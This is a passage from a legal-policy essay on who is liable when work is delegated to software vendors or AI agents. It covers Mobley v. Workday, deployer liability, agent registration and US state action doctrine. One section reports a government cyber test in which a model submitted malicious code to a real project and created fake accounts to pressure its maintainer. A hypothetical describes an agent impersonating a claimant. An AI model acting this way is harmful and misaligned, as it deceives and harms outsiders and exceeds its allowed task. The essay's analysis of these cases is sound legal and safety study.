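Separating a company's businesses may also work less well in AI. Ehrentraud, Lloyd Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Big tech regulation*, consider two ways to regulate technology giants that offer financial services. One legally separates the financial business from the rest of the group, and the other sets rules for the whole group, including the parent company. They observe that a technology group's subsidiaries often share data and technical systems. An AI company may use one model in every product, so separating its hospital business from its advertising business would leave their most important connection, the shared model, in place.

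The comparison with banks fails most clearly for harms that happen while the company is healthy. Bank regulators fear a bank's collapse because essential activities collapse with it. An AI developer can be profitable and well run while its model denies benefits to thousands of eligible people or opens the wrong floodgate. The activity has then failed without the company failing, which meets the first of Borio and colleagues' conditions for an activity-based rule. The second condition often holds too, since an agency can require tests of a floodgate controller without knowing about the developer's other products.

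## When a task is handed to a vendor or to an AI agent

Derek Mobley says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use hiring software from Workday, a large supplier of personnel systems, and that all of them rejected him. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. *Mobley v. Workday* is the fullest American test so far of whether a software vendor takes on a legal duty because of the work its product does for customers.

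Mobley is Black and over 40, and he has anxiety and depression. He relies on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act, so his case doesn't depend on any AI statute. These three older federal laws against discrimination at work bind employers and employment agencies, and Workday says it is neither.

The main rulings so far in Mobley's case against Workday concern which claims may go forward and who should be notified of them. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a case, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they add up to a plausible legal claim. No court has yet decided whether Mobley's allegations are true or found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

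### Why the "employment agency" claim failed

Mobley first argued that Workday was an employment agency. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that complaint in January 2024 but let him try again. He had given few details about his applications and, according to Duane Morris' *California Court Dismisses Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* (2024), no facts showing that Workday helped recruit or select anyone. He also had not said whether the tools screened people by the employer's criteria, Workday's own algorithms or a mixture of the two, according to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024). That omission became important later.

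His second complaint was more specific. It said he had applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 one morning and been rejected at 1:50, and that Hewlett Packard had turned him down for a job whose requirements matched the contract work he was already doing there. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, supported him in its *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2024). It argued that Workday was both an employment agency and the employers' legal agent, according to Workforce Bulletin's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*.

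In her 2024 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted only the second argument. The statutes define an employment agency as someone who regularly undertakes to "procure" employees for an employer, and courts read "procure" as "find". Mobley found the vacancies himself, on sites such as LinkedIn, and encountered Workday's software only after he had decided to apply. Because screening existing applicants isn't finding them, she permanently dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency.

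The category of employment agency does depend on a function, but that function is finding candidates, which is different from the work Mobley was complaining about. Other products might have come closer. For example, Fetch, a feature that joined the case later, brings past applicants to recruiters' attention, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

### The delegated function test

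All three statutes define "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer. To decide who counts as an agent, Judge Lin used a test from *Williams v. City of Montgomery*, a 1984 decision of the federal appeals court in Atlanta. Under that test, an outside body can be liable as an employer if the employer has handed it functions that employers traditionally exercise, such as hiring or firing.

Mobley alleged that employers had handed Workday the task of rejecting applicants or moving them on to an interview, and that Workday's software took part in the choice. That task is traditionally the employer's, and it is central to these laws, which forbid refusing to hire people on grounds such as race. If Mobley proves these allegations, Workday counts as an employer under the test and has an employer's duty not to discriminate.

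The test does not depend on the vendor's size or how it built the software. The July 2024 order compares Workday with a company that ran an employer's pension scheme and calculated benefits from tables that favoured men. In an older case, a court held that company liable as the employer's agent. Under Workday's argument, the pension company could have avoided liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation.

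Judge Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without the employers' knowledge. The lawyer accepted that an employer could be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. Without a claim against the vendor, nobody would be liable for the deliberate discrimination. Judge Lin thought Congress had closed this gap when it wrote "any agent" into the statutes.

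Unlike the EU AI Act or Colorado's new law, the delegated function test doesn't need a list of covered tasks, because a court can apply it to any task the employer used to do itself. But the vendor takes on only the duties that already bind its customer, and only where a statute extends them to agents. If a dam's operator gave a vendor control of the floodgates, these discrimination laws wouldn't protect the people downstream. Those people would need another law that imposed duties on dam operators and on anyone doing the operators' work.

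### Applying an employer's rules or taking part in the decision

Most business software helps with a task that employers used to do themselves, so the test needs a limit. Judge Lin asked whether the software applies the employer's criteria "in a rote way" or participates in the decision.

If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and illegally discards everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker isn't the employer's agent, because its product had no part in choosing whom to hire. Neither is a company that supplies the email system for sending rejections. Mobley's complaint, by contrast, alleged that Workday's tools used machine learning to recommend some candidates and reject others, and the judge treated rejections in the middle of the night as a sign that no person had made the decision.

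The timing of a rejection is limited evidence of who chose the rule behind it. An employer might require a nursing licence and set the software to reject anyone who says they don't have one. The rejection would arrive within seconds, at any hour, even though the rule was entirely the employer's. The timing was enough to make Mobley's claim plausible, but at trial he would have to show whose rule the software was applying.

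In her 2025 *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied the same limit to Workday's own products. If Workday's software sorts applicants only by criteria the employer chose, it is no different from the spreadsheet. She also rejected Workday's argument that it makes no recommendations because its AI can't reject anyone without some employer involvement. One of its tools grades how well an applicant's skills match the job, from "strong" to "low". A recruiter who sees "low" has arguably received a recommendation, even if the recruiter sends the rejection.

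### The missing element of control

Agency law ordinarily requires that the agent be under the other party's control, which the *Williams* test leaves out. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, defines a legal agent as someone who acts on another's behalf and under the other's control, with the consent of both. An employer can't inspect Workday's scoring model or correct it while it works, so Workday could argue that it is an independent supplier.

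Judge Lin discussed customers' control over Workday only briefly, and she counted its absence against Workday. In *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), the federal appeals court that covers California had refused to let employees sue individual supervisors. It reasoned partly that employers control their supervisors closely, so making the employer pay is enough to stop supervisors from discriminating. Mobley had not alleged that customers tightly controlled Workday, so Judge Lin concluded that suing Workday would not be redundant in the same way.

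Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, tries to supply the missing element from the *Restatement* itself. The principal (the party the agent acts for) must have the right to control the agent, even if it rarely uses that right. The *Restatement* also accepts that someone can be an agent even if the principal may not direct their professional judgement. A client can't tell a lawyer how to reason, but can give instructions and end the relationship. Employers can likewise turn Workday's features off, reconfigure them, audit the results, overrule a score or cancel the contract. The employer keeps the formal power while the vendor does the moment-to-moment screening, an arrangement Chang calls "Functional Control Inversion".

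Chang adds that the threshold for agency is low, citing a federal appeals court that requires only a "minimal level of control" for agency and much more for employment.

This is a fair reading of the *Restatement*, but it may count too many vendors as agents. Any customer can cancel a service or ignore its output. An employer can do both with a salary survey, and nobody would call the survey company its agent.

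Evidence that the employer controlled the software also weakens the evidence that the vendor participated in the decision. An employer that configures the software more has stronger control, but the product then looks more like a spreadsheet that applies the employer's rules. If the vendor's own model contributes more, the vendor's part in the decision is clearer, but the employer's control is weaker. Chang's theory works best between those extremes, where the employer sets the aim and the vendor chooses the method. Human recruiters often work that way, so such arrangements exist, but plaintiffs would have to prove that a particular product works that way too.

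Chang's defence could leave Mobley worse off than Judge Lin's reasoning does. Chang wants courts to give "agent" its ordinary common-law meaning, as the Supreme Court's 1992 decision in *Nationwide Mutual Insurance v. Darden* suggests they should. A higher court might agree and then find that a right to cancel or reconfigure is too little control. Mobley's claim would then fail for lack of control, which is not part of the *Williams* test.

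Chang is more convincing on whether claims like Mobley's can survive with less support from federal agencies. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, and in January 2025 the EEOC withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring. Some lawyers expected such claims to fail as a result. But Judge Lin had relied on the words of the statutes and on older cases, not on the EEOC. HR Dive reports that in March 2026 she similarly held that the end of deference did not disturb earlier rulings that the age discrimination law protects job applicants.

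### How much weight the recommendation carries

Chang would decide whether a vendor is an agent by "decisional weight", meaning how far the vendor's output determines the result. The vendor would be an agent if recruiters almost never reject its recommendations, even though they could, but not if they treat a recommendation as one consideration among several. The table compares this test with Judge Lin's two orders.

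| What the vendor supplies | Judge Lin's orders | Chang |
|---|---|---|
| A spreadsheet that the employer uses to filter by age | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| A candidate database with no scoring | Not discussed | Not an agent |
| Scores that recruiters almost always follow | Agent, if the allegations are true | Agent |
| Scores that recruiters weigh among other things | Enough, for now, to include the applicant in the case | Not an agent |
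| An open-weight model that the employer runs by itself | Not discussed | Publisher is not an agent |

The two differ most in the fourth row, which matters to Workday's defence. Under Chang's test, the same product with the same settings could make Workday an agent of a company whose recruiters approve every score, but not of one whose recruiters read each CV. Workday may have no way of knowing how each customer's recruiters use the scores. If it doesn't, it can't tell in advance whether it owes applicants anything.

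Judge Lin avoided the problem, at least at the early stage, by holding that applicants could proceed together regardless of how much weight each employer gave the scores, because all the applicants had allegedly competed on unequal terms. This approach is easier to apply and probably gives vendors a better reason to test their products. But it moves away from the idea that the employer has handed over the decision, since a score that a careful recruiter considers and rejects hasn't decided anything.

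Industry usually objects that this liability would cripple companies that sell software by subscription. Chang replies that staffing agencies have operated under it for decades, and that vendors and employers can divide the cost by contract. Colorado's ban on shifting fault by contract will limit such agreements there.

Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have included the delegated function test. They define an "agent" as anyone who acts for an employer to exercise a function the employer traditionally exercised, including through an automated decision system. These rules give vendors clearer notice than a federal trial judge's reading of an old statute.

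### From one applicant to a nationwide case

In May 2025 Judge Lin let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which other people may choose to join. It covers people aged 40 and over who have applied for jobs since September 2020 and whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The AI's result must have reached the employer or caused an automatic rejection. The only effect of this step, called preliminary certification, is that possible members receive notice. The standard is roughly that of a plausible complaint, and Workday may challenge the group again after both sides exchange evidence.

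Workday objected that 1.1 billion applications "were rejected using Workday" in the period, and that notice might invite hundreds of millions of people to sue. Chang gives 1.1 billion as the number of applications processed, not rejected. The figure isn't a count of people the AI turned down, and in its May 2025 order the court called it a rough estimate that ignores the limits on who can join.

In July 2025 the judge added features from HiredScore, a company that Workday had bought the year before, to the case. Workday argued that HiredScore was a separate product with different algorithms, but she left that question for the later stage, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday could still exclude a customer by showing that the customer had received no scores or rankings, or had never screened anyone with the AI features.

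The plaintiffs filed new complaints in 2026 that added claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Judge Lin allowed these claims to proceed in June. Workday had argued that its liability must depend on its customers' liability. Judge Lin disagreed, because California's highest court had held that an agent is directly liable for what it does on the employer's behalf. So an applicant could win against the vendor without proving a case against any employer. She struck out the theory that Workday was also liable for screening its own job candidates, because the plaintiffs didn't have permission to add it.

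Applicants also lost a dispute over evidence in May 2026, when a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over data from its bias testing. The judge held that attorney-client privilege protected the data because lawyers had curated it (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*). The ruling gives vendors a reason to run such tests through their lawyers, which could keep the results from the people who most need them.

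More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the group and to refuse separate nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. It says employers' recruiters made every decision, so a court could only decide job by job whether Workday acted as the employer's agent. It also says that for most of those who joined, there is no evidence that its AI scored them, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. The plaintiffs' statements cover 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. Workday says applicants to both groups reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence.

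That last argument is suggestive but limited. Most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, so similar stories from both groups don't show whether older people did worse where the AI was on. A proper comparison would need applicants' ages and scores. The hearing is due on March 9, 2027.

An appeals court may not rule on the delegated function test for years. In July 2026 Judge Lin denied Workday an immediate appeal on whether applicants can bring this kind of age claim, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The appeals court that covers California has never decided whether an outside company can be liable as an employer's agent under these statutes.

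### When no person performs the task

Workday's best defence is that a recruiter makes the decision. But an employer might tell an AI agent to fill a vacancy, and the agent would write the advert, question applicants, reject most of them and send an offer without a recruiter. This is an easier case than Mobley's under the delegated function test, because the software determines the result without human judgement.

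It is harder to say who the employer has delegated the task to. An AI agent is not a legal agent. The *Restatement* treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, and in *Mobley* the alleged agent is Workday the company. If the employer bought a finished hiring agent from a vendor, the vendor is the obvious candidate. If the employer gave its own instructions to a general-purpose agent, the developer could argue that it never agreed to do any hiring, particularly if its terms forbid that use. But comparing its product to a spreadsheet would no longer help the developer, because the product took part in every choice.

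An AI agent may also do things that were never part of the task. Suppose a city uses an agent to clear a backlog of benefit claims, and the agent impersonates a claimant to get wage records from an employer. Impersonating claimants was never the city's function to delegate, but someone should still be responsible for what the agent did.

The city, as the deployer, is the natural starting point for liability because it chose the task, decided what the agent could access, and is easy for the claimant to find. A Canadian tribunal took this approach in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after the airline's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and made the airline pay. But Air Canada could have checked what its chatbot told customers about a published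 fare, whereas a city can't easily discover that a model sometimes impersonates people when it gets stuck. If liability depends on carelessness, the claimant may get nothing because the city wasn't careless.

The SAFE AI Act, the House discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies, would make developers liable for unintended acts by their systems. This would address a problem with legal rules that depend on intent, since there may be no human intention behind an AI agent's act. Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination, for example, failed because he had no facts showing that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. Another reason to hold developers liable is that they can fix a dangerous tendency for every customer at once.

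A rule like this needs to specify whose intention matters, though. If a city official told the agent to get the records "whatever it takes", the official may not have intended the impersonation, but invited it. A deployer that was never liable for such accidents would have less reason to limit what its agents could do. The developer should probably bear most of the liability for tendencies that it could have found and the deployer could not. The deployer should stay liable for giving agents careless instructions or excessive access.

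A vendor that sits between the model's developer and the city knows something about both. It chose the model and connected it to the city's records and email, so it is often best placed to notice that the agent has more access than the task needs. But vendors may be small, and an injured person would gain little from a judgment against a company with three employees and no insurance.

### Registering AI agents and building them to obey the law

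None of this helps someone who can't work out whose agent it was. For example, an employer that receives a forged request for wage records sees only an email address. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving individual instances of AI systems identifiers that others could use to look up information about them. A register could link each identifier to the person or company that put the agent to work.

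Like a car's number plate, an agent's registration helps a victim find the owner but doesn't show who caused the harm. Registration would be most useful for agents doing work that others rely on, such as dealing with benefits or controlling equipment. Requiring it for every agent would be burdensome, since one agent may start dozens of others for a few minutes each. Someone planning fraud won't register, so websites and public offices would have to refuse unregistered agents for certain transactions.

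In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when their users order them, above all in high-stakes settings such as government. They would put legal duties directly on the agents. Today's models can read ordinary legal language, so nobody would need to translate statutes into code.

The proposal suits government work well, because an official can refuse an unlawful order, and replacing officials with obedient software removes that protection. But an AI agent can't pay damages, so a person or company would still have to be held responsible when it broke the law. Many legal questions are also uncertain until a court settles them. Judge Lin needed 20 pages to decide which claims against Workday could proceed. An agent that refused every task whose legality was arguable would be of little use, so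 the duty makes most sense for clear prohibitions, such as those on fraud or breaking into computers.

### A government test that reached an outsider

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was examining the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos 5, a model developed by the private company Anthropic. The test ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real outside software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The Institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted.

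The Institute ran the test and was the deployer, with no separate vendor between it and Anthropic. A closed network would have kept the model away from the project. Under deployer liability, the first claim would therefore be against a public body. Anthropic trained the model and was better placed to know how it might behave under pressure. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". A rule on unintended acts would direct the claim at Anthropic, which could fairly reply that the test had removed protections it normally relies on.

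The maintainer hadn't agreed to any of this and couldn't tell who was behind the accounts. A register would have helped only if the website had required an identifier from each new account, because an agent that creates false identities won't identify itself voluntarily.

The Institute's follow-up work also gives reason for caution about relying on agents to follow the law. When the Institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall. Yet when asked separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful, so being able to state a rule was evidently not enough to make the model follow it. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it's unclear how they would behave in ordinary use.

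If the maintainer had suffered a loss, it would probably have been fairest to claim from the Institute first, because it chose to run the test on an open network. The Institute could then have sought a share from Anthropic if the model had a tendency that Anthropic knew about, or should have found, and hadn't disclosed. Dividing the cost that way would require records of what Anthropic disclosed and which safeguards were off, and only the Institute and Anthropic could keep those records.

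## How US courts decide that a private body is doing the state's work

Under the delegated function test, a vendor such as Workday can take on an employer's legal duties because it does work that employers traditionally do. American courts apply a much stricter test when a government hands its work to a private body. That body has to obey the Constitution only if a court finds that it is a "state actor", meaning that its conduct counts as the government's.

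Most constitutional rights limit only the government. The First Amendment, which protects free speech, begins "Congress shall make no law". The Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees fair procedure and equal protection, uses the words "No State shall". The clearest exception is the ban on slavery, which also binds private people. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The State Action Clause*, the Supreme Court established the general rule in the *Civil Rights Cases* of 1883, when it struck down a federal law against racial discrimination by private businesses open to the public. Peters (2017), in *The "Sovereigns of Cyberspace" and State Action*, recounts Justice Joseph Bradley's reasoning that a person wronged by another private person can look to state law for a remedy.

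### What a finding of state action brings

Section 1983, a federal civil rights statute, lets people seek damages from state actors who violate their constitutional rights. They must prove both the violation and that the defendant acted "under color of" state law, which roughly means using power that the state conferred. The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *West v. Atkins* (1988) that any state action meets the second requirement. The statute covers only power that comes from a state, a territory or the District of Columbia, so it doesn't cover a contractor working for a federal agency.

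A private defendant can have less legal protection than the official it replaced. Officials often have "qualified immunity", which protects them from paying damages unless they broke clearly established law. In *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), the Supreme Court refused this protection to employees of a company that ran a state prison, according to the LSU Law Center's *Liability of State Contractors*. The Court later made an exception for a private lawyer hired by a city to help with an investigation (*Filarsky v. Delia*, 2012).

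A private body that counts as a state actor takes on constitutional duties, such as giving people notice and a hearing before taking something from them, treating them equally and not punishing them for their opinions. These don't include a duty to prevent accidents. A prisoner who sues over poor medical treatment, for example, has to show "deliberate indifference" to a serious medical need, not just ordinary malpractice. In *Daniels v. Williams* (1986), a prisoner slipped on a pillow that a deputy had carelessly left on the jail's stairs. The Court held that such carelessness doesn't violate the right to due process.

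So even if a court treated a dam's private operator as a state actor, the family of someone who drowned because of a careless error would probably still have to rely on state accident law.

### Public function, compulsion and joint action

Under the Supreme Court's 2019 ruling in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck*, a private body can become a state actor mainly when it performs a traditional, exclusive public function, when the government compels it to do something, or when the government acts jointly with it.

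The evidence for a public function is mostly historical. A plaintiff has to show that the state has performed the task in the past and that private bodies have not.

To show compulsion, the plaintiff needs evidence that the government ordered the particular act, or encouraged it so strongly that the choice was really the government's. *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982) concerned private nursing homes that moved patients covered by Medicaid, a public insurance programme. Doctors and administrators made those decisions using their own professional judgement, so the U.S. Supreme Court found no state action even though the state funded and regulated the homes. The Court later explained in *West* that the answer could have been different if the homes had been applying a rule for which the state was responsible.

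Joint action requires evidence that the public and private operations are closely tied. In *Burton v. Wilmington Parking Authority* (1961), a restaurant that discriminated by race rented space in a public building from a state agency. The Court held that the state had become a joint participant in the business.

Lower courts divide up the tests differently. The federal appeals court that covers California counts four, and Peters describes a framework that combines them into two questions, one about the source of the power and one about who used it. A Yale Journal on Regulation commentary, *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck*, calls the doctrine arguably "conceptually incoherent". The public function test comes closest to a function-based trigger because it depends on the task, but very few tasks have met it.

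### From a company town to an electricity company

The best-known case to meet the test is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946). The Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation owned all of Chickasaw, a suburb of Mobile, including its homes, streets and sewers, and paid the deputy sheriff who served as the town's policeman. Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, stood on the sidewalk near the post office and offered people religious literature. The company required written permission for this, which she did not have, and when she refused to leave, the deputy arrested her for trespass.

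The Court overturned her conviction. An ordinary town could not have banned religious literature from its streets, and Chickasaw looked and worked like any other town, except that one company owned it. Anyone could drive in from the highway and shop there. The Court reasoned that owners who open their property to the public for their own advantage give up some control over it, and it judged the freedoms of press and religion more important than the company's property rights. It also noted that many Americans lived in company towns. In the early 1920s, about half the country's soft-coal miners lived in employer-owned houses.

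*Marsh* could have led to a broad doctrine. The Court described running private bridges, ferries, toll roads and railways as "essentially a public function", and a later court might have said the same about power stations or telephone networks. In 1968 the Court extended free speech rights to a private shopping centre, but it reversed itself in the 1970s. In separate cases from the 1930s to the 1950s, it treated elections as a public function, which stopped private political organisations in Texas from excluding Black voters.

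The broad reading ended with *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974). A private electricity company in York, Pennsylvania, cut off Catherine Jackson's power in October 1971, claiming that she hadn't paid her bills and had tampered with the meter. She argued that the Constitution entitled her to proper notice, a hearing and a chance to pay first. She lost six to three, according to the edited opinions in Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison, 419 U.S. 345 (1974)*.

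Jackson relied on several facts that seem to connect the company to the state. The company was heavily regulated and had something like a monopoly. A state commission had also accepted its published terms, which let it disconnect people who didn't pay. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, found each of these facts insufficient. The commission had allowed the practice but had not ordered it. To count as a public function, a task had to be "traditionally exclusively reserved to the State", so people's need for electricity wasn't enough, and Pennsylvania law put the duty to supply power on utilities, not on the state. Rehnquist wrote that the case would have been different if the company had been using a power associated with sovereignty, such as eminent domain, the power to take private land for public use.

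Rehnquist worried about how far a broader rule would reach. Doctors, lawyers and a grocer selling milk also provide arguably essential goods and services under regulation, and nobody thinks the Constitution governs everything they do.

Justice William Douglas thought it was a mistake to dismiss the facts one by one, since together they showed a monopolist doing essential work under state supervision. He noted that a home without power is likely to become unlivable. Justice Thurgood Marshall pointed out that the majority's reasoning would seem to cover a utility that refused to serve Black customers. He also doubted that private liberty was at stake, because a town with one electricity company lacks the variety and choice that leaving private bodies free from constitutional rules helps to preserve.

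The dissenters better described what losing electricity means to a household, but the majority's rule has lasted. Under that rule, being essential or dangerous doesn't make a service a public function. Mistakes in supplying electricity or running a dam can kill people, but private companies have long done both, which is normally enough to defeat a claim that the task belongs exclusively to government.

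### "Traditionally" and "exclusively"

*Flagg Bros. v. Brooks* (1978) began when Shirley Brooks and her family were evicted from their apartment in Mount Vernon, New York, in June 1973. According to the text on Justia, the city marshal who oversaw the eviction arranged for a warehouse company to store their belongings. After a dispute about the charges, the company told Brooks to pay within ten days "or your furniture will be sold". New York law allowed such a sale without a court hearing.

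Brooks argued that settling a dispute over a debt is the state's job. The Court disagreed, because creditors and debtors have many private ways to settle disputes. It also rejected the argument that the state had compelled the sale, because, as Casebriefs summarises the holding, a law that permits a private act doesn't compel it. The marshal's involvement didn't help Brooks either, since she was complaining about the sale, which the warehouse had decided on by itself.

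In the sentence of the opinion that later courts quote most, the Court said that governments have traditionally performed many functions but that "very few" have belonged exclusively to them. This is why "exclusively" is much harder to satisfy than "traditionally". Cities have run parks, libraries and hospitals for generations, but so have charities and companies. The Court said that governments had handled education, policing, fire protection and tax collection more exclusively than they had settled debts, but it expressed no view on whether a city could escape the Constitution by delegating those tasks.

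Four years later, the Court dealt with one kind of education in *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), which concerned a private school in Massachusetts for teenagers who had struggled in ordinary schools. Public money made up at least 90% of the school's budget. When it dismissed several employees, they sued, partly because they believed it had punished them for what they had said. The Court accepted that the school served the public, but the state had only recently started to provide for these students, so the task had never been exclusively the state's. Public funding and regulation did not make the dismissals the state's acts either, because the state had no part in deciding them.

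The "traditionally" requirement is also hard to meet when a task is new. A service that appeared ten years ago has no long history, and if private firms were among the first to offer it, it can hardly become exclusive to government later. A plaintiff can try to describe the task as a modern form of something governments have always done, but that broader description usually covers private activities too. Texas's HB 1709 had a similar weakness, because the result depended on which step in hiring counted as the "decision".

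### The prison doctor

Quincy West tore his Achilles tendon playing volleyball in a North Carolina state prison in 1983. The state sent him to Samuel Atkins, a private orthopaedic doctor it paid about $52,000 a year to hold two clinics a week at a prison hospital. West said that Atkins put his leg in a series of casts, admitted that West would need surgery, refused to schedule it, and discharged him with his ankle still swollen. Prison rules did not allow West to see another doctor, even at his own expense.

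The Court held, without dissent on this point, that Atkins was a state actor, even though treating torn tendons is not exclusively a government task. By locking West up, the state had prevented him from finding his own doctor, so it owed him adequate care under the Eighth Amendment, which forbids cruel and unusual punishment. It had given that duty to Atkins, who accepted it by signing the contract. The Court based its decision on "the physician's function within the state system" rather than on whether he was an employee or worked there full time.

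The lower court had thought that a professional who uses independent judgement can't be acting for the state. It relied mainly on a case about public defenders, whom the state pays to represent people accused of crimes. They are not state actors when they defend a client, but the Supreme Court explained that this is because their job is to oppose the state, whereas a prison doctor cooperates with it.

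The Court also reasoned that if constitutional limits stopped applying once a state hired a contractor, the state could contract out every service it owes people, not only medical care, and leave those people with no way to enforce their rights.

A later case suggests that a contract isn't essential. In *Conner v. Donnelly*, a trial judge dismissed a prisoner's claim because the doctor had no contract with the state of Virginia (Justia). The federal appeals court reversed that decision in 1994, reasoning that the doctor's function was the same with or without a contract (Leagle).

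*West* is much closer than *Jackson* to the delegated function test in Workday's case. A court that follows *West* looks at what the government had a duty to provide and whom it asked to provide it, and can ignore how many private firms do similar work elsewhere. But *West* helps only people to whom the government already owed a constitutional duty. The ruling also only allowed West's suit to proceed, and he still had to prove deliberate indifference.

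### Public access television in Manhattan

New York State requires cable companies to set aside channels on which the public can show their own programmes, free of charge and on a first-come, first-served basis. A city may run these channels itself or choose someone else to run them. New York City chose the Manhattan Neighborhood Network (MNN), a private non-profit that was apparently set up for this purpose in 1991. The borough president, an elected official, picked its first seven board members.

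DeeDee Halleck and Jesus Papoleto Melendez made a film that accused MNN of neglecting East Harlem. MNN broadcast it, received complaints, and eventually suspended both from its services. They sued, saying MNN was punishing them for their views, which a public body running such a channel could not normally do.

The Supreme Court ruled five to four for MNN, in opinions that FindLaw reproduces. Justice Brett Kavanaugh first noted that cable companies, charities, churches, schools and libraries had all run public access channels since the 1970s, and that private operators had run Manhattan's from the start. The producers described the task more broadly, as running a public forum for speech. Kavanaugh answered that private owners often do this, for instance when a grocery shop puts up a noticeboard or a comedy club lets anyone perform.

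Kavanaugh thought the city's choice of MNN made no difference, because it was like granting a licence, a contract or a monopoly. He treated the state's detailed rules for the channels as ordinary regulation, as in *Jackson*.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that the majority was deciding a different case from the one before it. The city had obtained the channels in exchange for letting a cable company lay wires under its streets, and had then appointed MNN to run them. MNN hadn't opened a business and then become subject to rules. In her view, calling MNN a regulated private company was like calling a waiter an independent food seller whom the restaurant happens to regulate heavily.

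Sotomayor thought *West* should have decided the case. The majority distinguished it in a footnote, reasoning that a state must provide medical care to its prisoners, while a city has no constitutional duty to provide television channels. Sotomayor answered that North Carolina had no duty to imprison West either. In her view, the state had to treat him because it chose to imprison him, just as the city had to respect free speech because it chose to open a public forum.

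That reply works only if the channels were the city's forum, and the majority held that the city had no property interest in them. An unsigned comment in the Harvard Law Review, *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), suggests that New York could therefore avoid the ruling by changing its property law. Sotomayor's account of how MNN came to run the channels is more convincing than the majority's comparison with a comedy club. But *Halleck* is the law. *West* still covers duties that the Constitution clearly puts on government, such as caring for prisoners, but *Halleck* leaves much less room to apply it to services that a government merely decides to offer.

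### Large technology platforms

Prager University, which makes conservative videos and isn't a university, sued Google after YouTube restricted access to some of them. It argued that YouTube had become a public forum and so performed a public function. In its *Order Granting Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Federal Causes of Action* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no persuasive authority for treating running a video-sharing website as one of the "very few" exclusive government functions. The court's examples of functions that have qualified were holding public elections, governing a town and serving as an international peacekeeping force.

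The federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in *Prager University v. Google* (2020), relying on *Halleck*. It held that neither YouTube's many users nor the company's description of itself as a place for free expression made it a state actor. Prager had cited *Marsh*, but the court limited that case to companies that exercise all the powers of a town, which YouTube does not.

Other courts have reached the same result about online services since the 1990s, and Peters concluded in 2017 that the doctrine prevents the First Amendment from applying to companies such as Facebook. He wants judges to weigh a property owner's rights against those of the property's users, much as the Court did in *Marsh*. This would give users a better chance of winning, but owners could seldom predict the outcome.

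Prager's case shows that the public function test has little to do with power. A part-time doctor with two clinics a week is a state actor, but a company that influences what billions of people see may not be.

Users might do better with the compulsion test if the government had pressured the platform. The Harvard comment calls this "collateral censorship" and mentions senators who threatened Facebook with regulation if it didn't regulate itself. But such threats are seldom about a particular post or user, so it's hard to prove that the government was responsible for any one removal, especially if the company had its own reasons for it.

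### How outsourcing defeats exclusivity

Suppose that city officials have always decided appeals against parking fines. When the first city hires a company to decide them, a driver who gets no hearing can argue that this has always been exclusively the government's job. After 30 more cities sign similar contracts, the company's lawyers can cite them as proof that it isn't, and the contracts alone would have changed whether the Constitution binds the company.

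Private companies now run some prisons and carry out parts of elections. The Yale Journal on Regulation commentary argues that a court that looked only at who does the work today might therefore conclude that neither is a public function, even though the Supreme Court's leading examples include elections.

A court could answer that the test is about tradition, so it should look at the period before the outsourcing began. That's a reasonable answer for elections. It helps less with prisons, because the Supreme Court noted in *Richardson* that private people ran local jails in the eighteenth century and contractors were heavily involved in prisons in the nineteenth. It doesn't help with services that governments and companies began to provide at about the same time, such as public access television. Most tasks that governments now give to AI vendors will at least have an older, human version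 for comparison.

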